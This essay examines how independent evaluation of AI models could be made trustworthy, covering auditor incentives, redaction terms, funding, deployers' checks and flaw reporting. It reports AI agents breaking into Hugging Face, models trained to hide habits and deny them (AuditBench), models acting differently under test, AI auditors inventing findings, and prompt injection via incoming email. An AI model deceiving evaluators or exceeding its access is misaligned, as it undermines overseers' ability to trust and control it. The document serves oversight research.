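The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and a suspicious number of readings at these plants fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old contracts, and not just a few dishonest people, caused the false reports. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the biggest polluters cut the most.

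The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't fully show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks.

AI evaluation could adopt most of these measures. An independent body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random for each developer. The list would be short, and the body would have to account for specialities, since a biosecurity group such as SecureBio may not be the best choice to test for deception. But even a random draw between two groups would stop the developer from picking the more lenient one.

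Back-checks would also be fairly easy. A second team could rerun a random tenth of the tests on the same version of the model. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest that an oversight body inspect randomly selected evaluations. They also suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling the evaluators which cases are simulated.

Measurement is the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure the soot in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the risk of losing control of an AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are rushing to "verify" and "audit" before there are settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A back-check on METR's conclusions about Anthropic could confirm that METR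 ran the tests it described, but not that it interpreted the results correctly.

The Gujarat method would work better for the flaws that matter most to deployers. Anyone can check whether a summary includes the patient's allergy, so a second team could easily expose an evaluator who overlooked or played down omissions.

Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, which was probably one reason they reduced their pollution once auditors reported honestly. The White House Accord itself imposes no legal penalty on an AI developer that gets a bad report. Because the state required the pollution audits, the auditors didn't need to stay on good terms with the plants to keep their access. In the United States, only Illinois will require audits of AI developers.

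### What the 2026 agreements allow

Anthropic's evaluators get their money in very different ways. METR accepts donations, but it takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a significant amount of AI companies' computing for free, in the form of tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so donations can support a serious evaluator.

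Anthropic pays Accenture directly. When it announced the partnership, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said the money should come from pooled or government sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As a big customer, it has good reason to want to know about flaws, but a harsh report on Claude could be awkward for the part of its business that helps other companies deploy AI.

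This arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria. In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic's money. But Anthropic announced in September that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which is a lot to put at risk over one report. METR gets no money from Anthropic but couldn't do this work without the company's cooperation.

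It's harder to say how money affects OpenAI's assessors. METR's policy rules out a fee, while the terms that Mowshowitz quotes for Apollo Research and Goodfire deal with access and publication and don't mention pay. The terms on publication are clearer:

| Evaluator and developer | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Its main conclusions about risk, whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depend on it |
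| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | The rest of its report |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not set out in OpenAI's description | Lessons and findings as the work goes on, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

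Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under their agreement. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasises that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both are right. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one point but had to leave out most of its best evidence. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

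A right to redact "any non-public information" is very broad, because an embedded evaluator works mostly with non-public information. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend three conditions: the right should be narrowly defined to cover only sensitive information, the evaluator should keep editorial control, and the evaluator should state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. METR's agreement meets the last condition. Apollo's comes closer to meeting all three, because it bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

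Apollo accepted a different restriction. It can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety check. If there is no record of the check either way and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can't publish the claim, though it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company a lot of control over evidence that only insiders can provide.

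These terms improve on earlier practice. METR's older agreements required it to get the company's approval for some evaluation reports. In its study last spring, companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the public report. The newer agreements let evaluators tell readers when a redaction matters, so a deployer at least knows that something is missing.

Limits on access can also shape findings before anyone redacts them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI did agree to extra visits, which extended the work from two days to six, so that the investigators could address gaps in earlier versions of their report.

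### Why companies withhold material

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private either because it could help people who want to cause harm or because it is commercially sensitive, as with details of its computing power and training. The first reason is hard to argue with, because a report that explained exactly how to get past a filter for biological weapons would do more harm than good. The second is also reasonable up to a point.

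Charnock and colleagues add a legal reason for developers to share less with evaluators. Once a company shares board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, a court may be able to compel their disclosure. A developer that expects lawsuits, as most now do, may therefore share less even if it has nothing shameful to hide. Embedded evaluators will also come across secrets unrelated to their work, especially in internal messaging channels where staff discuss many subjects.

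A company could use any of these reasons to hide something embarrassing, and a reader couldn't tell. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent arbitrator make the final decision when a company and an evaluator disagree about access. They also want evaluators to be able to publish "insufficient evidence" as a proper result if the company withholds too much. This second proposal wouldn't require a new institution. If METR and Apollo both used the phrase, purchasing officers would soon learn to treat it as a warning.

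### Who counts as an independent auditor under the Accord

The White House Accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator but doesn't define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. The accord also doesn't specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might invite a team of specialists to examine whatever they wanted, while another could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report.

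Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms qualify. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN has also asked for rules, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." Both could still be right despite their self-interest. It is easy to verify that a definition is missing, and honest auditors are usually the first to lose business when nobody enforces standards.

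Accreditation, their favoured solution, could still cause problems. It rewards documented procedures and formal independence, which large audit firms are good at, but finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test takes other skills. If Gyges is right about METR's social ties, strictly applying the rules for financial auditors could exclude METR, one of the few groups that can do this work, and leave it to firms that are more independent but less able. Desai does accept that technical evaluators and assurance professionals can both contribute, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

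State law isn't much more precise. Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, which rules out the most obvious conflicts. But an auditor that earns half its income from one developer might still qualify if "financially independent" only means owning no shares. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would let them publish unfavourable findings without fear of being sued by the developer, but it could also prevent deployers from suing a careless evaluator.

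### Where the money could come from

Each source of funding creates its own problem:

| Who pays | Who would probably choose the evaluator | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | The developer | It can start now | Strict evaluators may lose work |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | An independent fund | Developers pay but can't choose | It needs a new law |
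| Deployers | The deployers | The tests can match real uses | Many will wait for others to pay, and none can compel access |
| Insurers | The insurers | A missed flaw costs them money | They may ignore harm they don't cover |
| Government | A public agency | The law can compel access | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Donors | The evaluator decides what to study | No fee from developers | Donors have their own priorities, and access still depends on developers |

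Kalkar and colleagues favour the levy. A law would require companies to pay into a fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would have a role in running the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto that work. Kalkar and colleagues belong to an evaluation foundation, and such a law would bring more money into their field. Still, their design is the closest of these to the system that worked in Gujarat.

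A levy has precedents in the United States. Fees from public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees that support the FDA's review of their medicines. Drug makers still have influence, since they take part in negotiations over the programme's terms every five years, but they can't choose a more lenient regulator to review their applications.

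In Britain, the financial regulator can order a review of a firm by an outside expert. The firm pays, but the regulator can choose the expert. This would be a useful compromise for AI because it doesn't require a central fund. A state agency could keep a list of evaluators, pick one for each developer and send the developer the bill.

Developers could also set up a pool without waiting for a law. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome decision. But the board still depends on Meta for later payments. A trust for AI evaluation would have the same weakness when its initial money ran low, though having six funders would give it some protection if one withdrew.

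Deployers would probably ask more practical questions than anyone else. They could jointly pay for an evaluation that included very long documents, for example. But deployers that didn't pay would also benefit unless the report stayed confidential, and confidentiality would reduce the scrutiny that makes sharing safer. Rx-360 handles a similar problem in drug audits by selling the report to later buyers, which creates a conflict of interest.

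Insurers have a particular reason to care about flaws that everyone misses. An insurer that covers a hundred hospitals can cope with a few unrelated claims a year, but a flaw in a model that all the hospitals use could produce a hundred claims at once. The insurer would therefore gain a lot from a second evaluator with different methods. However, it could also protect itself by excluding AI from its policies, which would be much cheaper than paying for an evaluation.

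Public funding means evaluators don't need developers' money. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models and also supports METR. But government bodies have trouble matching developers' salaries, and a new administration can change what they look for. For these reasons, Kalkar and colleagues think the body overseeing evaluators may need protection from political shifts and salary caps. The safest arrangement is probably a levy to fund basic evaluations, plus some public or donated money for questions that neither developers nor deployers want to ask.

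### The plan for medical AI laboratories

American medicine has already tried to build a system of shared AI evaluations. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed a network of laboratories that would test medical AI and produce reports for hospitals to share. A small hospital without data scientists could then learn how well a model worked on different groups of patients. Two of the co-authors were federal health officials. Several others belonged to the Coalition for Health AI, a private group that set out to create the laboratories.

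The coalition's members included Microsoft, Google and large hospital systems such as the Mayo Clinic. Start-ups and Republican members of Congress objected that the plan would give incumbents power over their smaller competitors. A hospital system that develops its own AI might run the laboratory that tests a rival's product, and large companies could afford the testing more easily than a new firm. The coalition reasonably replied that large hospitals have the patient data and expertise that a good test requires. AI evaluators face the same difficulty because the people best able to judge a product often work for an organization that sells one.

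The national network still hadn't been built by late 2025. By then, senior health officials in the Trump administration had publicly distanced themselves from the coalition, and it had turned to more modest work. It promoted a standard form on which developers describe how they built and tested a model, and it published voluntary guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. The form is useful, but the developer fills it in, so a hospital that wants an independent test still has to find one or run its own.

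## When to rely on a shared evaluation and what to keep checking

A hospital that finds an independent evaluation still has to decide how much of its own checking it can replace with that evaluation. That depends on what the evaluator examined and whether the hospital would notice any remaining flaw before it harmed a patient.

### Six conditions for relying on a report

The evaluation has to cover the version of the model that the deployer uses and what the deployer uses it for. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluation record to name the system's version, components and outside tools, its permitted and excluded uses, the people who operate it or are affected by it, and the decisions that humans still make. A hospital purchasing officer could compare such a record with the hospital's plans in an afternoon.

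It is hard to check that a model in use is the version that was evaluated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer their models over the internet. All nine had dated or versioned names for their models, but only Anthropic's safety documents named the exact version evaluated, and even there some figures came from other versions. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety documents. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A deployer can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version instead of a general name. It should also check who runs the model. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not have.

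The evaluator also needs enough access and time to support the claim. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000, the same formula gives about 300,000 tests. A few hundred questions can therefore provide useful evidence about common mistakes but almost none about rare disasters. Claims about the developer's monitoring need logs and interviews instead. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR did the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, so readers should assume that older reports rest mostly on outside tests.

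The report should list what the evaluator did not test. If it doesn't mention long documents, a hospital can't tell whether the evaluator found no problems with them or never tried them. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators separate what passed, what failed and what they could not assess because information was missing.

Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, including who paid for the evaluation, what else they sell to the developer and who could redact the report. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, but it helps readers decide which findings to check more closely. A favourable finding on something the payer cares about deserves more checking than an embarrassing one.

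The result also needs an expiry date. A calendar date alone works badly because the model may change before then, so Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers. A large change in the model's abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, drift in its answers to a fixed set of questions would require updated documents, and any change to its instructions, filters or tools would require a notice. They concede that developers might tune their models to the fixed questions. A deployer who doesn't receive such notices could more crudely treat a report as expired when the model version changes or after six months, whichever comes first. The six-month limit is useful even if the model stays the same, because staff find new uses for it.

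Last, the deployer needs the full report and someone who can understand it. Kalkar and colleagues would give deployers only the findings relevant to their own systems, to protect the developer's secrets. Such an extract should be enough if it includes the tests and the exclusions, but a press summary is not. Whoever reads the report needs to understand both testing and the deployer's work, and a small hospital could reasonably share such a person with neighbouring hospitals.

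### Which failures a deployer can make good

These conditions resemble the ones European banks must meet before they use a provider's audit reports. If a condition isn't met, a deployer can still rely on the shared evaluation as long as the deployer could find the flaws it missed, at an acceptable cost, before they did serious harm.

| Problem with the report | Can the deployer make up for it? |
|---|---|
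| It covers a different use | Usually, by testing its own use |
| It has expired or covers an earlier version | For common flaws, by rerunning its own tests |
| The evaluator saw no logs or internal systems | Not for claims that depend on them, such as whether monitoring works |
| It lists no exclusions | Only if the evaluator supplies them on request |
| The evaluator hid a conflict of interest | No |
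| The deployer has only a summary | Only by getting the report |
| Nobody at the deployer can read it | Yes, by hiring or sharing a reader |

A hidden conflict of interest is the worst of these. The deployer could repeat some of the tests and confirm that the evaluator ran them properly, but this wouldn't reveal which tests the evaluator had chosen not to run. A concealed payment also gives the deployer good reason to doubt the rest of the report.

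If a failure means the deployer can't rely on the shared evaluation, the deployer should treat the model as unevaluated on that point. The deployer may still use the model, just as people use plenty of unevaluated software for unimportant work.

### A small firm, a bank and two hundred hospitals

A ten-person firm that uses a model to draft emails can rely on a short public summary that fails half of the six conditions if somebody reads each draft before sending it, because staff can catch most mistakes before they do harm. The firm can't check whether the developer keeps its messages private, so it needs outside evidence for that, such as a SOC 2 report. If the firm lets the model send emails by itself, it can no longer rely on the summary, because nobody reads the drafts and an attacker might be able to steer the model with instructions hidden in an incoming message.

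A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants is in a much harder position. Kalkar and colleagues say the need for independent evaluation should depend on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is, whether the system uses sensitive data, and whether people can contest its decisions. Most of these factors are a concern in loan scoring. If the model wrongly scores an applicant too low, the rejected applicant can't see the error, and the bank may not notice it.

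The bank has statisticians and years of records, so it can test the model on past applicants. But it only knows whether the people it lent to repaid, so the test won't reveal whether the model wrongly rejects a kind of applicant that the bank has always rejected. One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the people the model would turn down, which costs some money but produces evidence that no outside evaluator has. The bank should also compare approval rates for each type of loan, since problems in individual positions at pymetrics didn't show up in the overall average.

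The model's version matters more to the bank than to the small firm. Borrowers take months or years to default, so an unannounced change to the model could affect thousands of decisions before the bank sees any effect in repayments. The bank shouldn't rely on an evaluation of a model whose version it can't keep from changing.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same triage assistant, which suggests how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. For one arrival in 1,000, it badly underrates a serious illness. If each hospital has 100 arrivals a day, this happens 20 times a day across all of them. But each hospital sees it only about once every ten days, and its staff would probably take each case for an ordinary mistake, since people make them too.

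If one hospital tests the assistant on 50 past cases, it has only about a 5% chance of seeing the error. If all 200 hospitals each test a different set of 50 cases and pool the results, they cover 10,000 cases and should see the error about ten times. The chance that they all miss it is around one in 22,000. With little work each, the hospitals can find a flaw that none of them could reliably find alone, but only if somebody collects the results.

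The hospitals could also start using the assistant at different times. The first ten would encounter about 30 of these errors in a month, and could find many of them by comparing the assistant's suggestions with patients' later diagnoses. The other 190 could wait for the results. All 200 need to be able to sort patients without the assistant, in case every hospital in a region has to switch it off on the same day.

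| | Firm drafting emails | Bank scoring applicants | Two hundred hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would notice an error | The person reading the draft | Often nobody for years | Staff might see a case but miss the pattern |
| Conditions that must hold | Few | All six, especially the version | All six |
| Own checks | Reading each email | Tests on past and randomly accepted applicants | Local cases, pooled with other hospitals |
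| Second outside evaluation | Unnecessary | Useful, though the bank can do much of it | Necessary |

A single hospital's patients face the same risk from the triage assistant whether one hospital uses it or two hundred do. But a second evaluation costs the same in both cases and could protect far more people when two hundred hospitals use the assistant, so the number of hospitals affects whether that evaluation is worth paying for.

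### Estimating what two evaluations missed

A second evaluation finds more flaws and also allows an estimate of how many both evaluations missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once.

Suppose one evaluation finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second evaluation found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If it is equally good at finding the flaws that the first one missed, then its 30 flaws are half of the total:

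estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the two found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The standard 95% range for the total is about 50 to 70, so 0 to 20 flaws could remain.

Software engineers adopted capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues wanted such estimates to help a team decide whether to keep inspecting (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, 2001). A group of hospitals could likewise use the method to decide whether to pay for a third evaluation.

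Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, including 40 that neither evaluator can find. Of the other 60, the first evaluator finds two-thirds and the second finds half, independently. They again report 40 and 30 flaws with 20 in common, so the estimate is again 60. The hospitals would think about 10 flaws remained, when the true number is 50.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from three incomplete logs, in experiments where the true number was known. When the simulated logs lost records independently, the 95% range contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro raised the losses by a fifth for actions that one of the three logs could not show, the range was hardly any wider but contained the true number only 19% of the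 time. Theodoro concludes that users have to judge whether the method's conditions hold from the design of the logs, because they can't detect a problem from the estimate. For AI evaluations, this means asking whether the two evaluators shared tests, graders or access.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team reads training logs while a group of nurses checks summaries, they will have few findings in common even if both do excellent work. If they find 40 and 30 flaws with only 5 in common, the formula gives a total of 240. The method therefore works best for two evaluators who look for the same kinds of flaw with separately written tests. A deployer who wants to find as many new flaws as possible should instead choose evaluators who work differently, so one pair can't serve both purposes well.

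Staff also have to decide which findings describe the same flaw. If they miss five matches, the overlap falls from 20 to 15 and the estimated total rises to 80. Theodoro had the same problem. In one test environment, matching records by what they described instead of by an exact identifier cut the method's success rate from 95% to 40%.

### Planting flaws to test the evaluator

Researchers can also estimate what an evaluator misses by planting known flaws and counting how many it finds. If it finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate is about 80%. If it also reports 32 real flaws, the total number of real flaws is probably around 40, with 8 missed. But 20 planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, which would leave between 3 and 23 real flaws unfound.

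Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could find flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They made 24 flawed copies, such as one that underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients, and mixed them with 8 clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. Liu and Yang didn't tell it that they had planted flaws, and it could only query the models for predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, so repeating the audit didn't catch that model's flaw.

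The same auditor also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed. Most of these described something real but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A deployer should confirm findings before counting them, especially in a capture-recapture estimate, where invented flaws would inflate the total. For the same reason, the test should include clean models. In a test designed by an outside AI agent, the evaluation system described in *EnvOS* (2026) accepted 12 of 39 corrupted cases as clean and rejected 3 of 16 sound ones.

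A detection rate applies only to the kind and amount of work in the test. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers and asked language models to find them. The models found 50% of the errors when given one paper at a time and 2.8% when given large batches, where they also made up findings. A hospital that chooses an AI auditor based on its score on single records shouldn't give it a thousand records at once.

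Planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. The person planting them can include only flaws they have thought of, so nobody would have planted the long-document flaw without already suspecting it. Once somebody suspects a flaw, planting it takes little work. Liu and Yang added the flaw to their models' output instead of retraining the models. Larkfield could similarly write a small program that deletes one allergy from some of its summaries of patients' notes, then check whether its evaluator detects the omission. It would have to use test copies so that the altered summaries don't affect patients' care.

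### Choosing a second evaluation

The best direct evidence for using a different method comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With ordinary conversation it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. When it also received transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it did slightly worse overall, at 30.9%, but it found different things:

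| Hidden habit | Found with conversation alone | Found with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

If the runs are independent, two runs with conversation alone would find these two habits 73% of the time on average. Replacing one of them with a run that used Petri's transcripts would raise that to 85%, even though the transcripts lowered the investigator's overall score. The usual gain is probably smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues picked out these two habits for the large difference between the methods. The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the habits into the models, so they may not hold for flaws that arise by accident.

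The easiest way to run a second evaluation is to give the first evaluator's saved answers to a different grader. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) compared automated graders on identical answers from the same model and found that they disagreed in 22 of 25 attack categories. Regrading could therefore reveal a good deal about the scores, but it can't show how the model would do on tests that the first evaluator never ran.

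The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes outside assessments that confirm the developer's work, by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, from those that use the assessor's own methods. Repeating tests often turns up mistakes in how they were run, but it does little to raise the effective number of evaluators.

Deployers can also rotate evaluators, using one for this version of the model and another for the next. This costs little more than a single evaluation per version. The drawback is that a flaw only the second evaluator can find goes undetected until its turn. A new embedded team also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and there are few teams to choose from. A sensible compromise would be to keep the embedded team for several versions and rotate the evaluators who test the finished model. If each new evaluator also repeated some of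 the previous one's work, the overlap would help show how much either had missed.

### What local tests can find

Even with two good evaluations, a deployer should test the model in its own use, because it has the real documents, patients or customers and can choose the cases it is most concerned about. If the model drops an item from 5% of very long records, a hospital that tests the model on its 50 longest records has a 92% chance of seeing at least one omission. If the rate is 1%, the chance falls to 39%, and the hospital would need the 299 records from Kaur's calculation to reach 95%.

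These figures assume that whoever checks the summaries notices every omission, which they probably won't after the thirtieth record. Listing the important items in each record before reading its summary helps. The hospital should keep the records and lists and repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or filters change. Repeating the test can also help the hospital detect unannounced updates itself.

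A deployer ought to read its contract before testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly, while the others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have broader clauses about competing products that might cover benchmarking. A hospital checking its own summaries seems unlikely to get into trouble under the broader clauses, but it may hesitate to publish the results. A large customer could ask for written permission to test the model and share the results.

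### How a warning reaches other deployers

If the hospital finds the long-document flaw, the bank and the software firm need to know, because they use the same model. At present, the developer could easily be told about the flaw without the other two hearing of it.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when other models might have the same flaw. The forms differ so much that anyone reporting a flaw to several organisations has to start again with each one. OpenAI's form on the website Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. Many AI researchers didn't know which reporting channels existed.

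FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, replaces these with a single form. The user first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which people should report through special channels because even possessing it can be illegal. These answers determine the later questions, and only six fields are compulsory. The system then produces a report in a standard format that computers can process, and suggests where to send it. The hospital could send the report to the developer, a public database of AI incidents and a security body such as CERT in one submission, or download it without sending it to anyone.

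This is a real improvement, but it doesn't yet reach the bank, because the recipients are developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread from a model to the products built on it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had already complained at a workshop in 2024 that it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw that affects both a developer and the deployers using its model, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

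The developer could close much of this gap, because it knows which customers pay for the model and which version they use. A deployer could ask for a contract term requiring the developer to report serious confirmed flaws within, say, a week. The two hundred hospitals could also keep a shared log of the model's version, the date, the type of case and what went wrong. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model's version and how it was accessed, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

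Confidentiality makes it harder to report a missing allergy, since the best evidence is a real patient's record. The hospital can often invent a record of the same length instead and check that the model makes the same mistake on it. Commercial secrecy is harder to work around, because a bank may not want a rival to learn what it uses the model for, and only 3 of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports. Drug makers solved a similar problem by having Rx-360 handle the communication.

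Deployers also worry about liability. If a hospital reports that the model omitted an allergy, a patient's lawyer could use the report to show that the hospital knew about the flaw from that day on. Outside researchers have their own legal worries, so *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for safe harbours to protect people who look for flaws and report them in good faith. A safe harbour for deployers should be narrower, so that a hospital can't escape responsibility for a flaw just by reporting it. It could stop a court from treating the report itself as an admission, while leaving an injured patient free to sue over the injury.

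The third obstacle is that a warning can help attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. The risk depends on the flaw. Attackers gain nothing from knowing that a model drops items from long documents, so the hospital should warn everyone at once. If the model leaves a security check out of the code it writes, deployers first need to know which code to inspect, and publishing the details can wait until they have had time to repair it. Some delay is reasonable, but a developer shouldn't be able to use it to hide an embarrassing flaw indefinitely.

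### Whether to require a second evaluation

A good argument for relying on a single evaluation is that qualified evaluators are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, notes that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and independent evaluators would probably agree. A second team embedded at one developer is unavailable to examine another. Under the assumptions of the 100-flaw example, one deep evaluation finds 68 flaws and a second, independent one adds about 14. Four teams would find 272 flaws if each evaluated a different but similar developer. They would find only about 163 if two teams independently evaluated each of two developers, and the other two developers would go unexamined. The second evaluation would add even fewer flaws if the teams shared blind spots.

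It would also cost at least $1 million at the second of the four assurance levels. Each new team adds people and computers that might leak a developer's secrets or a recipe for a biological weapon. On this view, the money would be better spent on making the one evaluation deeper.

The best argument for requiring a second evaluation is that a single one reveals very little about its own quality. An evaluator who misses half of all flaws can write a report that looks just like one from an evaluator who misses a tenth. The harm from a missed flaw also grows with the number of deployers, while the cost of the evaluation doesn't. A second evaluator may even improve the first one's work, as the back-checks in Gujarat may have done.

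The two sides are partly arguing about different evaluations. The scarcity of specialists and the need for secrecy are strong objections to a second embedded team with the same access as the first. They hardly apply to nurses with long records, or to testers who question the finished model, because these people neither need the developer's secrets nor come from the same small group of specialists. Testing from outside isn't necessarily worse, since the investigator in the AuditBench experiments did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

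Requiring two evaluations of every model would therefore waste a lot of effort. A better rule would require a second evaluation, by a different method, where the harm is severe or hard to reverse and many deployers depend on the same result. The triage assistant would clearly need one. The bank could meet much of the requirement with its own tests if someone independent checked them, and the firm drafting emails wouldn't need to do anything.
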